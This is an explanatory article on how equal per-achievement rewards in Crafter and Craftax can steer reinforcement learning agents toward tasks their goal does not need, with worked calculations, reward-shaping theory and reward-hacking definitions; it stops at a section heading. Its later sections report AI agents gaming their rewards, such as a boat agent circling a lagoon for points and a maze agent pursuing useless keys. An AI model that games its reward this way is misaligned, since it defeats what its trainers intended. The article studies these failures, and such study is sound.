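# Rewarding every achievement equally: how it draws reinforcement learning agents to tasks their goal does not need

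## What an achievement reward pays for, and when an achievement is unneeded

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a scoring rule gives it a number called a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the program to make highly rewarded behaviour more frequent. In several games that researchers use, the scoring rule rewards a list of achievements, which are named events, such as collecting wood or making a stone sword, that the game records the first time they happen. Often every achievement earns the same reward.

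The person training an agent may care about only one item, such as the diamond in Crafter, a small survival game. Mining a diamond takes an iron pickaxe but no sword. Yet the standard reward gives one point each for a wood sword, a stone sword and an iron sword, the same as for the diamond. In *SCALAR*, Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that agents trained on this reward made the swords in more than 80% of their games. A system they trained only on the skills leading to a diamond made almost none.

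Making a surplus sword may be harmless, but rewarding it does real damage if the reward changes which behaviour earns the most, because then even a perfect learner would act differently from how the trainer wants. The damage is milder if the best behaviour stays the same and the agent spends much of its training on skills the goal doesn't require. Sometimes practising one of these skills, such as fighting zombies, makes the agent better at something else.

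### Agents, frames and returns

An agent is the program that plays the game. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes, and in most of these experiments the policy is a neural network. An episode is one playthrough, from the start until the player dies or time runs out. A frame is one step of play, in which the agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the game advances one tick.

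Hafner (2021) introduced Crafter in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* and allowed each agent one million frames of training. In *Craftax*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) rewrote the game to run about 250 times faster and trained agents for a billion frames, which they equated to more than six years of non-stop human play.

The sum of the rewards in an episode is the return. Most algorithms work with a discounted return, in which later rewards count for less:

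r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at frame t, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number just below 1. Worlds and monsters vary randomly, so training aims to maximize the average of this quantity over many episodes. At γ = 0.99, the value Matthews and colleagues chose for their main runs, a point 100 frames away counts for about 0.37 of a point now, and a point 600 frames away for about 0.002.

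An agent can earn a high return without reaching its goal, so researchers also report a success rate, the share of episodes in which the agent reaches a given achievement or goal. DreamerV2, the best of the three algorithms that Hafner trained with rewards, averaged a return of 9.0 near the end of its million frames, with a diamond success rate of 0.0%. A million frames is a small budget, and the swords may not be the cause, but the return alone would not have revealed the lack of diamonds.

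### The game

Crafter is a simplified, two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Each episode generates a new 64-by-64 grid of grassland, forests, lakes and mountains with caves, so memorising a sequence of moves does not work. The agent sees the nine-by-seven area of cells around the player and the player's inventory. It has 17 actions for moving, interacting with whatever is in front of the player, sleeping, placing objects and making tools. If the player does not meet an action's requirements, the action has no effect but still uses up the frame.

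The player has levels of health, food, water and rest. The last three fall over time. Drinking from a lake restores water, eating cows and ripe plants restores food, and sleeping restores rest. When any of the three reaches zero, health starts to drop, and at zero health the player dies and the episode ends. Zombies roam the grassland, more of them at night. Skeletons shoot arrows in the caves, and walking into lava kills the player. If the player survives, the episode ends at 10,000 frames.

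Many later experiments use Craftax-Classic, the fast rewrite by Matthews and colleagues. It keeps the 22 achievements and nearly all the rules, with small changes such as a fixed cap on how many creatures can be alive at once. The same team also built Craftax, a much larger game with nine floors, dungeons and magic. Some recipes differ between the two games. In Craftax, an iron pickaxe also requires one stone, according to *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026).

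### The road to a diamond

The player first collects wood from trees with bare hands and uses some of it to build a table. Next to the table, it makes a wood pickaxe from one more piece of wood and can then break stone. With one wood and one stone, it can make a stone pickaxe at the table. Only an iron pickaxe breaks diamond. To make one, the player needs one wood, one coal and one iron, and must stand near both the table and a furnace, which it builds from stone. *Mars* (2024), which works with altered versions of Crafter, lists these amounts in the game settings it prints alongside its own changes.

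The achievements leading to a diamond don't have to come in one fixed order. According to *SPRING* (2023), a player can mine coal with a wood pickaxe or anything better, while iron needs at least a stone pickaxe. So coal can come before the stone pickaxe, and the furnace can come before or after the iron. Human play shows this flexibility. Hafner recorded 100 episodes by five expert players, who collected coal in 86% of them but made a stone pickaxe in only 78%. They found iron in 53%, built a furnace in 32%, made an iron pickaxe in 26% and collected a diamond in 12%.

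The trip requires only 9 wood, 5 stone and 1 iron, according to Zabounidis and colleagues. The hard part is finding the ores and staying alive in the meantime. In Craftax-Classic, iron makes up about 3% of stone tiles and diamond 0.5%, though every map has at least one diamond.

### Prerequisites, survival acts and the rest

Ten of the 22 achievements are on this path: collecting wood, stone, coal, iron and diamond, placing the table and the furnace, and making the three pickaxes. The game's rules require a player to complete the other nine before collecting a diamond.

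The other twelve are unneeded in the strict sense that no rule requires them for getting the diamond, but they can still be useful. Drinking, eating a cow and waking up after sleep are part of staying alive. A quick and lucky run could reach a diamond without any of the three, but a long search usually can't, and Zabounidis and colleagues treat keeping up health through sleep, food and water as a condition of success.

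The player must drink, eat and sleep repeatedly throughout the episode to survive. Their system uses a language model to work out what each skill requires, and they therefore instruct the model not to list these acts as one-time prerequisites. Only the first drink earns an achievement reward. Later drinks help only indirectly, by keeping the player alive to earn whatever reward is still to come.

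That leaves nine achievements that an ordinary diamond run needs neither as steps nor as upkeep:

- making the wood, stone and iron swords
- collecting a sapling, planting it, and eating the grown plant
- placing a stone
- defeating a zombie and defeating a skeleton

The line between needed and unneeded achievements is unclear. An agent that Hafner trained for 50 million frames blocked cave entrances with stones to keep zombies out at night, and sometimes tended whole plantations for a steady supply of food. The instructions in *SCALAR* list a wood sword among the items that can help an agent survive. But a sapling takes roughly 600 frames to ripen, which is a long wait for an agent whose goal is a diamond.

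The time and materials an unneeded achievement takes vary just as much. Park, Cho and Ahn (2025), in *CrafterDojo*, give the example of a player who places a table, makes a wood pickaxe and makes a wood sword in three steps. The sword takes one frame and one piece of wood. An iron sword takes one wood, one coal and one iron, the same materials as an iron pickaxe. A player who has found only one piece of iron and makes the sword first has to find another for the pickaxe before going for the diamond.

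These labels depend on the goal. If the trainer wants the agent to eat a plant, the sapling becomes a prerequisite, and the pickaxes, the furnace and the iron become unneeded.

### Rewards as weights

A little notation makes it easier to compare reward schemes. Number the achievements i = 1, 2, …, 22. Let uᵢ equal 1 if the agent unlocks achievement i at least once in the episode, and 0 if it does not. Let wᵢ be the number of points the designer attaches to that first unlock. Leaving aside a small term for health that Crafter adds, the reward for an episode is

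R = Σ wᵢuᵢ

With discounting, each unlocked achievement contributes wᵢγ^(tᵢ) instead, where tᵢ is the frame of its first unlock. A reward scheme is then a choice of weights. Four choices matter for the diamond:

| Achievements | Equal credit | Goal-only | Route-only | Skill-structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 during the diamond skill, otherwise 0 |
| Prerequisites (9) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 during the matching skill, otherwise 0 |
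| Survival acts (3) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0, unless the designer makes one a skill |
| The rest (9) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Equal credit gives the same reward the first time an agent unlocks each achievement. A goal-only reward credits only the diamond, which matches the trainer's wish exactly but gives an untrained agent almost nothing to learn from. An agent that Hafner had act at random placed a table in 4.4% of episodes and made a wood pickaxe in 0.3%, and its success rate for collecting stone rounded to zero. An agent that starts out like this would almost never receive the reward for the diamond.

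A route-only reward fills the gap by paying for the prerequisites too, and still pays nothing for swords.

A skill-structured reward changes its weights during training. While the agent practises making a stone pickaxe, it is rewarded only for the stone pickaxe, and the next skill has a different reward. The notation fits this scheme a little loosely because the skill rewards in *SCALAR* track changes in the inventory instead of first unlocks, and some add a tiny reward for moving closer to an object such as a table.

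Designers can also give achievements different nonzero weights. In the larger Craftax game, Matthews and colleagues made harder achievements worth up to eight points.

### A fault only relative to a narrower goal

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between what the reward pays for and what the designer wants. Nobody can diagnose it from the weights alone.

Hafner built Crafter to measure a wide range of abilities in a single game, and Hafner's poster gives the aim as unlocking 22 achievements per episode. Equal credit for each achievement is the intended measure for that purpose. Crafter's official score uses a different formula, which is also meant to favour breadth. Making each of the three swords is one of the abilities being tested, so an agent that skipped the swords to reach a diamond sooner would fail to show three of those abilities.

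The mismatch arises when someone trains an agent on this reward but wants it to collect diamonds. The comparison agents in *SCALAR* trained on equal credit for all 22 achievements, as is standard for the game, but Zabounidis and colleagues then compared them on how often they collected a diamond. The swords these agents made were therefore not a mistake under their training reward.

Suppose the goal is to collect a diamond and each achievement earns one point. A run that unlocks everything except the diamond earns 21 points, while a run that unlocks only the diamond and its prerequisites earns 10. Only the second run reaches the goal, but equal credit gives the first more than twice as much reward. The highest possible score, 22, includes the diamond. An agent with enough time, iron and health can make every sword and still collect the diamond, so equal credit pulls it away from the goal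 only when one of those is in short supply.

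## How equal credit can change the best policy: a worked example

A small calculation shows how many diamonds equal credit can cost when time, iron or health is short. Averaged over many episodes, uᵢ is simply the success rate of achievement i, written pᵢ here. Without discounting, and again leaving out the small health term,

average return = Σ wᵢpᵢ

When every weight is 1, this is the sum of the 22 success rates, so a one-point rise in any other rate makes up for a one-point fall in the diamond rate.

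### Two routes from the iron pickaxe

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose two policies play identically until the player has made an iron pickaxe. On route A, the player then looks for a diamond right away. On route B, it first makes the swords it still lacks, which requires finding a second piece of iron, and then looks for a diamond. The other 18 achievements have the same success rates on both routes, so they don't affect the comparison.

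| | Diamond rate | Three sword rates, added up | Goal-only return | Equal-credit return from these four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Route B | 0.45 | 2.40 | 0.45 | 2.85 |

Route B finds a quarter fewer diamonds but earns 1.95 more points per episode. If these were the only two policies, a perfect learner trained on equal credit would choose route B.

Route A wins only if the diamond is worth more than 14 points. If the diamond is worth w points, route A scores 0.60w + 0.30 and route B scores 0.45w + 2.40, so A comes out ahead when 0.15w is more than 2.10. Leaving the diamond at one point and cutting each sword to less than 1/14 of a point, about 0.07, has the same effect. A route-only reward gives no points for swords, so route A wins without any tuning.

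The 14 is the number of sword points gained for each diamond lost, and it depends on the routes. If route B lowered the diamond rate by only 0.05, the diamond would need to be worth more than 42 points. If it lowered the rate by 0.30, the diamond would need to be worth more than 7. The smaller the loss, the larger the reward needed to prevent it, so a designer who wants to fix the problem by making the diamond more valuable has to know this ratio in advance.

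Even a small risk of death can cause a loss of this size. Suppose the player has a 0.1% chance of dying in each frame, and the detour for the swords takes 300 frames. About 74% of players survive it, so the detour lowers a diamond rate of 0.60 to about 0.44.

Competition for iron is not enough by itself to change the best policy. Suppose a player has one piece of iron, a chance q of finding another, and a chance p of finding a diamond once it has the pickaxe. If time is plentiful and the two chances are independent, making the pickaxe first earns 1 + p + q on average. Making the sword first earns 1 + q + pq, which is less unless a second piece of iron is certain. So even under equal credit, the best policy spends scarce iron on the pickaxe, because the player can then earn another point by finding a diamond. An agent that makes the sword first is making a mistake even by its own reward.

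### Discounting favours whatever is close

Discounting changes these sums because later points count for less. At γ = 0.99, a point 5 frames away is worth about 0.95 now and a point 300 frames away about 0.05, so the near point counts roughly 19 times as much. At γ = 0.999, the near point is worth almost 1 and the distant one about 0.74, a ratio of only about 1.3.

Suppose the player can make a sword in 5 frames and could reach a diamond in 300, and each is worth 1 point. At γ = 0.99, making the sword first adds 0.95 points to the discounted return and delays the diamond by 5 frames, which subtracts about 0.002. Giving up the diamond altogether would subtract only 0.05. The reward for the diamond would have to be about 19 points to match the sword's discounted value. A diamond only 20 frames away, however, is worth 0.82. An agent trained this way may well collect a diamond that it happens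 to see but have very little reason to search for one.

Discounting alone causes some of this. Suppose one policy finds a diamond in 45% of episodes, always after 200 frames, and another in 60%, always after 300. At γ = 0.99, the quick policy has a discounted diamond value of 0.060 and the reliable one 0.029. The quick policy would therefore score higher even if only diamonds were rewarded, although it finds fewer of them.

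Training skills separately brings each reward closer, but it can create a similar problem where one skill ends and the next begins. A skill trained in isolation to collect iron earns its reward when the iron is in the inventory, however little health the player has left. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore let the discounted return continue past the end of each skill. If the player reaches the ore with low health and a monster nearby, the later skills earn less, which lowers the iron skill's return.

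### A changed optimum and divided effort

In the two-route example, equal credit changes the optimum, so the best policy under it is worse at collecting the diamond. An agent can also miss the diamond when the best policy under its reward would collect it every time. In that case, the agent's effort is divided, and it has not yet learned the best policy because its training went to other tasks.

With ample time and safety the optimum still includes the diamond, though an ideal collector of everything might pick it up late.

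Real agents fall short of this ideal for several reasons. Training frames are limited, and an agent learns little about finding diamonds from the frames it spends on the way to a sword. Early deaths end episodes before the agent reaches the rarer achievements. The learning algorithm also has fewer successes to learn from when an achievement is rare. For example, 1,000 episodes might contain 400 stone swords and only one diamond. Finally, one neural network has to hold every skill, and Hafner warned that agents with limited capacity may earn their reward by mastering easy tasks and ignoring hard ones.

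Hafner's results look like this kind of shortfall. DreamerV2's return of 9.0 was well below the human experts' average of 14.3. An agent that misses so many points is far from following the best policy for its reward, so its failure to collect diamonds is poor evidence of what that policy would do.

One way to tell the two effects apart is to improve the learner with more frames or a larger network. If effort was divided, the diamond rate should rise. If the optimum has changed, a better learner moves closer to route B, and the diamond rate may fall. Another test is to score a policy that is good at finding diamonds under equal credit. If it beats the sword-making agent on that score, the sword-making agent has failed to maximize its own reward. Retraining with a route-only reward doesn't distinguish the two effects, since a higher diamond rate would be expected in both cases.

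Some risk of death remains even for a perfect player, and it can make a detour dangerous enough to change the best policy. But deaths from clumsy play become rarer with training.

### Shaping rewards that leave the best policy alone

Designers often want the help of intermediate rewards without any change to the best policy. Adding such rewards to guide learning is known as reward shaping, and Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out a form of it that is safe. The designer gives every state s of the game a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

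F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Leaving aside γ, the agent gains when the potential rises and pays the same amount back when it falls.

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations* illustrate why an agent rewarded for moving forward should lose points for moving back. A bicycle has to reach a goal worth 100 points, and it loses one point per step. If the designer adds three points for each step in the right direction and subtracts nothing for going back, riding in a circle earns more than reaching the goal. The designer can instead assign potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the road and reward changes in potential. A step forward still adds three points, but a step back subtracts three, so riding in a circle earns no extra points. The slides quote an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which this circling occurred, with a simulated bicycle riding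 around its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

The guarantee comes from a sum in which nearly everything cancels. Over an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_N, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so these terms cancel. The starting potential is the same whatever the agent does. In a task that never ends, with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, the last term shrinks to zero, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount. As Klassen notes, because this holds for every policy, shaping of this form also preserves near-optimal policies.

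Games like Crafter do end, and then the last term remains. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible end states. The first gives 100 points and has potential 10, while the second gives no points and has potential 1,000. With shaping, the agent receives 100 + 10γ for entering the first and 1,000γ for entering the second, so it prefers the second whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Grześ proposes setting the potential to zero in whatever state an episode stops, including when it stops because time runs out.

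### Why a count of unlocks fails the test

Equal credit closely resembles potential-based shaping applied to a goal-only reward for the diamond. Let Φ(s) be the number of other achievements the player has unlocked so far. Without discounting, the shaping term F is 1 whenever the player unlocks one of them and 0 otherwise. Adding F to the point for the diamond gives exactly the equal-credit reward.

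The difference is at the end of the episode. The count starts at zero, so the shaping rewards add up to the final count. To satisfy Grześ's condition, that whole sum would have to be subtracted at the last frame. A player who finished with 15 unlocks besides the diamond would lose 15 points and keep only the point for the diamond. Route A would then score 0.60 and route B 0.45. Crafter never subtracts these points, so the points for the swords stay in the total and route B scores higher.

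With discounting, the correct formula also deducts points during the episode. A player with n unlocks loses (1 − γ)n points in every frame without a new unlock. At γ = 0.99 and ten unlocks, that is 0.1 points per frame. In a long episode, these deductions take back almost all the credit for unlocks, and the final deduction hardly matters once discounted. If the player dies at frame 200, though, the discounted final deduction is still about 0.13 points per unlock. Crafter's equal credit includes neither kind of deduction.

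Failing the test does not prove that equal credit does harm in Crafter. Ng and colleagues showed that an added reward that fails the test may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows something more about the environment. Knowing that a game allows plenty of time and poses little danger could be enough to rule out that harm, but the game in the two-route example does not meet those conditions.

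A shaping reward that passes the test can still leave the agent's effort as divided as before. For example, potential-based shaping could give points for swords and take them back at the end. The best policy would be unchanged, but an untrained agent would still be encouraged early on to get swords.

The choice of potential therefore matters for learning speed. The ideal potential of a state would be the best return the agent could still earn from there, and Klassen describes an approximation from the 1999 paper that is built from subgoals. An agent in a grid has to pick up four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. The potential is

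Φ₀(s) = −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5

where n is the number of subgoals the agent has accomplished and t estimates how many steps the goal would take by the direct route. Each flag raises the potential by t/5. The equivalent for a diamond would count the nine prerequisites, leave out the swords, and drop to zero when the episode ends.

### When is one reward a safe stand-in for another?

Potential-based shaping adds to the true reward, but often the designer has only a stand-in, or proxy, for it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when training on a proxy can make an agent do worse on the true reward, and one of its examples involves equal credit.

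A robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its proxy reward is one point per room. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, the proxy never ranks a less valuable set of rooms above a more valuable one, because even the two least valuable rooms together are worth more than the kitchen. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the attic and bedroom together still earn two proxy points to the kitchen's one, but they are worth only 2.5. Equal credit is safe in this example as long as the true values are not too unequal. For someone who only wants diamonds, those values are as unequal as they can be, because a sword is worth nothing.

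Skalse and colleagues call two rewards hackable, for a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies that the rewards rank in strictly opposite orders. Otherwise the rewards are unhackable. A reward is trivial if it gives every policy in the set the same value, and two rewards are equivalent if they put all the policies in the same order. Their main theorem concerns environments with finitely many states and actions:

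If a set of policies contains an open set, then any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on it are equivalent on it.

Roughly, a set of policies is open if any small enough change to the action probabilities of any policy in it gives another policy in the set. The set of all policies that choose actions at random from fixed probabilities in each state contains an open set. On the full set, a proxy must therefore be trivial, rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, or be hackable.

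The argument is simpler for policies that can choose a behavior at random at the start of an episode and keep to it. Suppose, generously, that a perfect policy unlocks all 22 achievements every time, and an idle policy unlocks none. A third policy makes all three swords but never collects a diamond. The swords require eight other unlocks, so it earns 11 points. A mixture that follows the perfect policy in 25% of episodes and the idle one in the rest collects a diamond 25% of the time and averages 5.5 points. The sword policy therefore scores higher than the mixture under equal credit but lower under a goal-only reward.

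In general, some mixture of the best and worst policies matches any given policy on the true reward, and some mixture matches it on the proxy. If these mixtures differ, the two rewards rank the given policy and any mixture in between in opposite orders, as in the example. Avoiding this requires the two mixtures to be the same for every policy, which makes the rewards equivalent. The theorem allows policies to use the full state of the game, while a real agent in Crafter sees only the cells around the player. The example helps with this gap because the coin argument needs only these particular policies.

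Route-only rewards can also be hacked, so this is not an argument for them. A policy that completes all nine prerequisites but never finds a diamond earns 9 of the 10 available points. A policy that plays perfectly in 45% of episodes and scores nothing otherwise averages only 4.5 points, even though it finds a diamond in 45% of episodes.

Skalse and colleagues proved that the theorem still applies when we consider only policies within any fixed distance of the best proxy score. But the harm within such a set can be tiny. If the best equal-credit policy collects all 22 points, a policy within 0.01 of that score must find the diamond in at least 99% of episodes. If the best policy resembles route B, the policies near it find diamonds in about 45% of episodes. The rewards are hackable in both cases, but the trainer has a serious loss only in the second.

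Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as arguably too strict, and stress that hackable rewards may never be hacked in practice. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition from Laidlaw and colleagues, which is much closer to what a trainer wants to know. Under it, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable only if the best policy for the proxy does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. If route A is the reference and route B is the best equal-credit policy, route B scores 0.45 on the true reward and route A scores 0.60, so equal credit is hackable, provided that the correlation holds. Equal credit is not hackable by this definition in a world with ample time.

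Skalse and colleagues also argued that any finite set of policies allows a proxy that is neither trivial, nor equivalent to the true reward, nor hackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition for this: the policies' visit counts, meaning how often each policy is expected to take each action in each state, must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, such as routes A and B, the visit counts always lie on a line, and a non-trivial proxy must either rank the policies as the goal does, which makes it equivalent, or reverse them, which makes it hackable. Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that some safe proxy exists, which need not be equal credit.

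### A boat race and a maze full of keys

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent its researchers trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course and none directly for progress around it, though most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly. The researchers assumed the score would reflect that aim well enough, and used the game in an internal benchmark. Their agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in circles and collect a high score without finishing the course.

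Crafter's reward is less vulnerable to this problem. Only the first stone sword in an episode earns a point, so an agent can't keep collecting points by making more. The twelve unneeded achievements are worth at most twelve points, and once the agent has them, all the remaining points come from the diamond and the steps towards it. The diamond itself earns a point, whereas finishing the boat race earned nothing directly. Equal credit can still change a choice like the one between routes A and B.

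The boat's reward was wrong, but an agent can also pursue the wrong goal after training on the right reward. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates it in mazes with keys and chests. Opening a chest uses up one key, and only opened chests earn a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The researchers then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it tried to reach the keys shown in its inventory display in the corner of the screen and never opened the remaining chests.

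Collecting extra keys looks much like making surplus swords, but the two differ in how they affect the agent's score on its training reward. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent with a misspecified reward scores well on that reward while doing something unintended, whereas an agent whose goal has misgeneralised scores poorly on the reward it was trained with. The extra keys earned nothing and took time to collect. Under equal credit, each kind of sword earns a point, so making one is no sign of misgeneralisation. An agent that kept making swords after training on a route-only reward would be a better candidate for misgeneralisation.

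*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) returns to a version of this maze and also considers a goal that rewards collecting keys, a prerequisite, as well as opening chests. Whether the added reward does harm depends on the maze. With 3 keys and 10 chests, it encourages the agent to fetch keys earlier than it should, but the agent still has good reason to open chests. With 10 keys and 3 chests, the best behaviour under this goal usually involves long detours for every key within reach, which delay opening the chests in an episode of at most 128 steps. If this maze followed Crafter's rule and rewarded only the first key, collecting the other nine would earn no reward in itself, which would remove most of the incentive for those detours.

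## Crafter and Craftax: how the points were set

Crafter's reward includes a small health term in addition to the point for each first unlock. The reward falls by 0.1 for each health point the player loses and rises by 0.1 for each one it recovers. Health never exceeds nine points, so this term changes an episode's total by less than one, and rounding the total up gives the number of achievements unlocked. Hafner added no penalty for dying, because the health a player loses before it dies has normally already lowered its reward.

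### A score that counts rare successes for more

Agents train on this reward, but Hafner asked researchers to compare them on a different number, the Crafter score:

S = exp( (1/22) Σ ln(1 + sᵢ) ) − 1

Here sᵢ is the success rate of achievement i, as a percentage, over all the episodes in the million frames of training. The formula adds 1 to each rate, averages the logarithms of the 22 results, then exponentiates the average and subtracts 1. This is a geometric mean, and adding 1 to each rate prevents a single achievement at zero from making the whole score zero.

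The logarithm rises steeply near zero and then flattens, so a first success counts for much more than improving a skill the agent already has. Hafner's example is that collecting a diamond 1% of the time instead of never is real progress, while collecting wood 95% of the time instead of 90% is not. In the formula, the diamonds raise 1 + S by about 3.2% and the wood raises it by about 0.24%. The average return ranks the wood higher, since it adds 0.05 points per episode and the diamonds add 0.01.

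Because of this difference, Hafner warns that the score of an agent with limited capacity rises only slowly if the agent sticks to easy tasks. Researchers can see this in the score, but the score can't correct the agent's behavior because the agent never trains on it.

The score also gives the diamond no special weight. An agent that always unlocks 21 achievements and never unlocks the remaining one scores 80.9%, whether that one is the diamond or the wood sword.

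### The first results, from 2021

Hafner trained three algorithms on the reward, ten times each. Rainbow learns to estimate how much reward each action will bring. PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the policy directly in small steps. DreamerV2 learns a model of the game and uses it to plan. The table compares some of their success rates with those of an agent acting at random and the human experts.

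| | Random | Rainbow | PPO | DreamerV2 | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect sapling | 50.2% | 97.4% | 66.7% | 86.6% | 67.0% |
| Defeat zombie | 0.1% | 39.6% | 2.0% | 53.1% | 84.0% |
| Make wood sword | 0.3% | 9.8% | 20.1% | 40.2% | 45.0% |
| Make wood pickaxe | 0.3% | 4.8% | 21.1% | 59.6% | 100.0% |
| Collect stone | 0.0% | 0.2% | 3.0% | 42.7% | 100.0% |
| Make stone pickaxe | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 78.0% |
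| Collect iron | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 53.0% |
| Return | 2.1 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 9.0 | 14.3 |
| Score | 1.6% | 4.3% | 4.6% | 10.0% | 50.5% |

Rainbow earned more reward than PPO but had a slightly lower score. It was much better at collecting saplings and killing zombies, neither of which is needed to get a diamond. PPO made a wood pickaxe about four times as often and sometimes mined stone, so it got a little closer to a diamond despite earning less reward.

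That isn't evidence that saplings held Rainbow back, because the two returns differ by less than the spread between training runs and the algorithms differ in many other ways. Saplings are also easy to get, as the random agent's 50% shows.

Later agents did much better than these on the same million frames. Moon, Yeom and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning*, raised PPO's score from 8.17% to 15.60% without changing the reward. They made the network's layers about four times as wide and added two kinds of normalization, which keep its internal values and training targets in a steady range. This fits Hafner's remark about limited capacity, although the normalization may explain some of the improvement.

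### Easy and hard achievements

Equal points can also make it hard for an agent to learn what it has just done right. Zhou and Garg (2023) note in *Learning Achievement Structure for Structured Exploration in Domains with Sparse Reward* that the signal can be confusing because different achievements bring the same reward. In related work, Moon and colleagues froze a trained PPO network and tried to predict from its internal state which of the 22 achievements the agent would unlock next. Their predictions were right 44.9% of the time, but the median probability assigned to the correct achievement was only 0.24.

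Zhou and Garg divided the achievements into easy and hard sets by how often an ordinary agent reached them. They trained an agent with IMPALA, a widely used general-purpose algorithm, on a modified Crafter with 21 achievements. The agent reached 17 of them in more than 1% of episodes each, and these became the easy set. The other four became the hard set: making an iron pickaxe, making an iron sword, defeating a zombie and collecting a diamond.

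After a billion frames, IMPALA's average success rate was 93.9% on the easy set and 0.0% on the hard set. Zhou and Garg say iron tools are hard because many things must be in place at once. Diamonds come even later and are very scarce.

The zombie is on this list because of a rule change. In the modified game, an attack does damage only if it can kill the creature in one blow, so a weak player can't kill a zombie with repeated attacks. In the original game, DreamerV2 defeated a zombie in more than half its training episodes. Zhou and Garg also made the player immune to health loss and ended the episode after 100 frames without an unlock. The time limit complicates the study of diamonds, since a player on a long search could unlock an unneeded achievement to extend the episode.

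Their own system, SEA, works out from recorded games which achievements depend on which others, then trains the agent to reach one chosen achievement at a time. It averaged 92.5% on the easy set and 49.3% on the hard set, and collected a diamond in 4.2% of episodes. This version has no health reward, so the return can be calculated from the success rates as about 16.0 points for IMPALA and 17.7 for SEA. SEA's return was 11% higher than IMPALA's, while average success on the hard achievements rose from zero to almost half and the Crafter score roughly doubled, from 38.5% to 75.5%.

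Collecting a diamond takes ten achievements, counting the diamond itself. Eight are in the easy set, and two, the iron pickaxe and the diamond, are in the hard set. The hard set also includes making an iron sword and defeating a zombie, which aren't needed for a diamond, so a designer who gave extra reward for every hard achievement would also give it for those two.

### Craftax and the price of danger

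Craftax-Classic kept the flat reward of one point per achievement. Matthews and colleagues first tried the same reward in the full game, but found that it gave agents too little incentive to explore the dungeons, which begin one floor below the surface. Agents that went down usually died quickly and learned to stay away. The team reported no success rates for these early trials, so the size of the effect is unknown.

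They responded by sorting the achievements into four tiers:

| Tier | Points each | Achievements | Total points | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1 | 25 | 25 | All 22 from Crafter, making a torch |
| Intermediate | 3 | 18 | 54 | Entering the dungeon, opening a chest, making a diamond sword |
| Advanced | 5 | 15 | 75 | Entering the sewers, defeating a troll |
| Very advanced | 8 | 9 | 72 | Entering the graveyard, defeating the necromancer |

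Matthews and colleagues write that there are 65 achievements, but their full list has 67. The maximum reward they use, 226 points, matches the list.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the tiers change the choice at the ladder. Suppose a player can expect 4 more points if it stays on the surface. If it goes down, it unlocks 1.5 dungeon achievements on average and has an 80% chance of dying before it gets back. Players that do get back still collect their 4 points. With w points per dungeon achievement, going down is worth

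1.5w + 0.2 × 4

This comes to 2.3 at one point per achievement, so the player should stay on the surface, and 5.3 at three points, so the player should go down. Going down becomes the better choice when w is a little over 2.

Even with flat rewards, going down to the dungeon is better once the player can expect only one more point on the surface, because the expected gain below is 1.7 points. A perfect planner would therefore finish its work on the surface and visit the dungeon last. Agents that avoided the dungeon may have failed to discover this. They also died quickly underground, so they had few frames in which to learn how to survive there.

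The health term makes the reward for entering harder to discover. A player that enters at full health and dies loses up to nine health points, which subtracts up to 0.9 points from its reward and cancels most of a one-point reward for entering. If entering earns three points, the player still gains about 2.1.

After the change, agents did enter the dungeon fairly often. As training went on, the best agent, PPO-RNN (PPO with memory), had a falling success rate for defeating zombies, and it ignored eating a plant entirely. Zombies live only on the surface, and Matthews and colleagues explain that the agent gave up achievements worth fewer points there for ones worth more below ground. All the agents they compared had the tiered reward, so the comparison doesn't measure how much of this shift the tiers caused.

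Higher points did little to help agents learn achievements they almost never reached. None of the agents made progress in the two upper tiers, and they very rarely reached the second floor below the surface. An agent that never reaches an achievement learns nothing from its reward, whether it is worth one point or eight. Training PPO-RNN for ten billion frames instead of one billion barely helped.

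### Difficulty is not relevance

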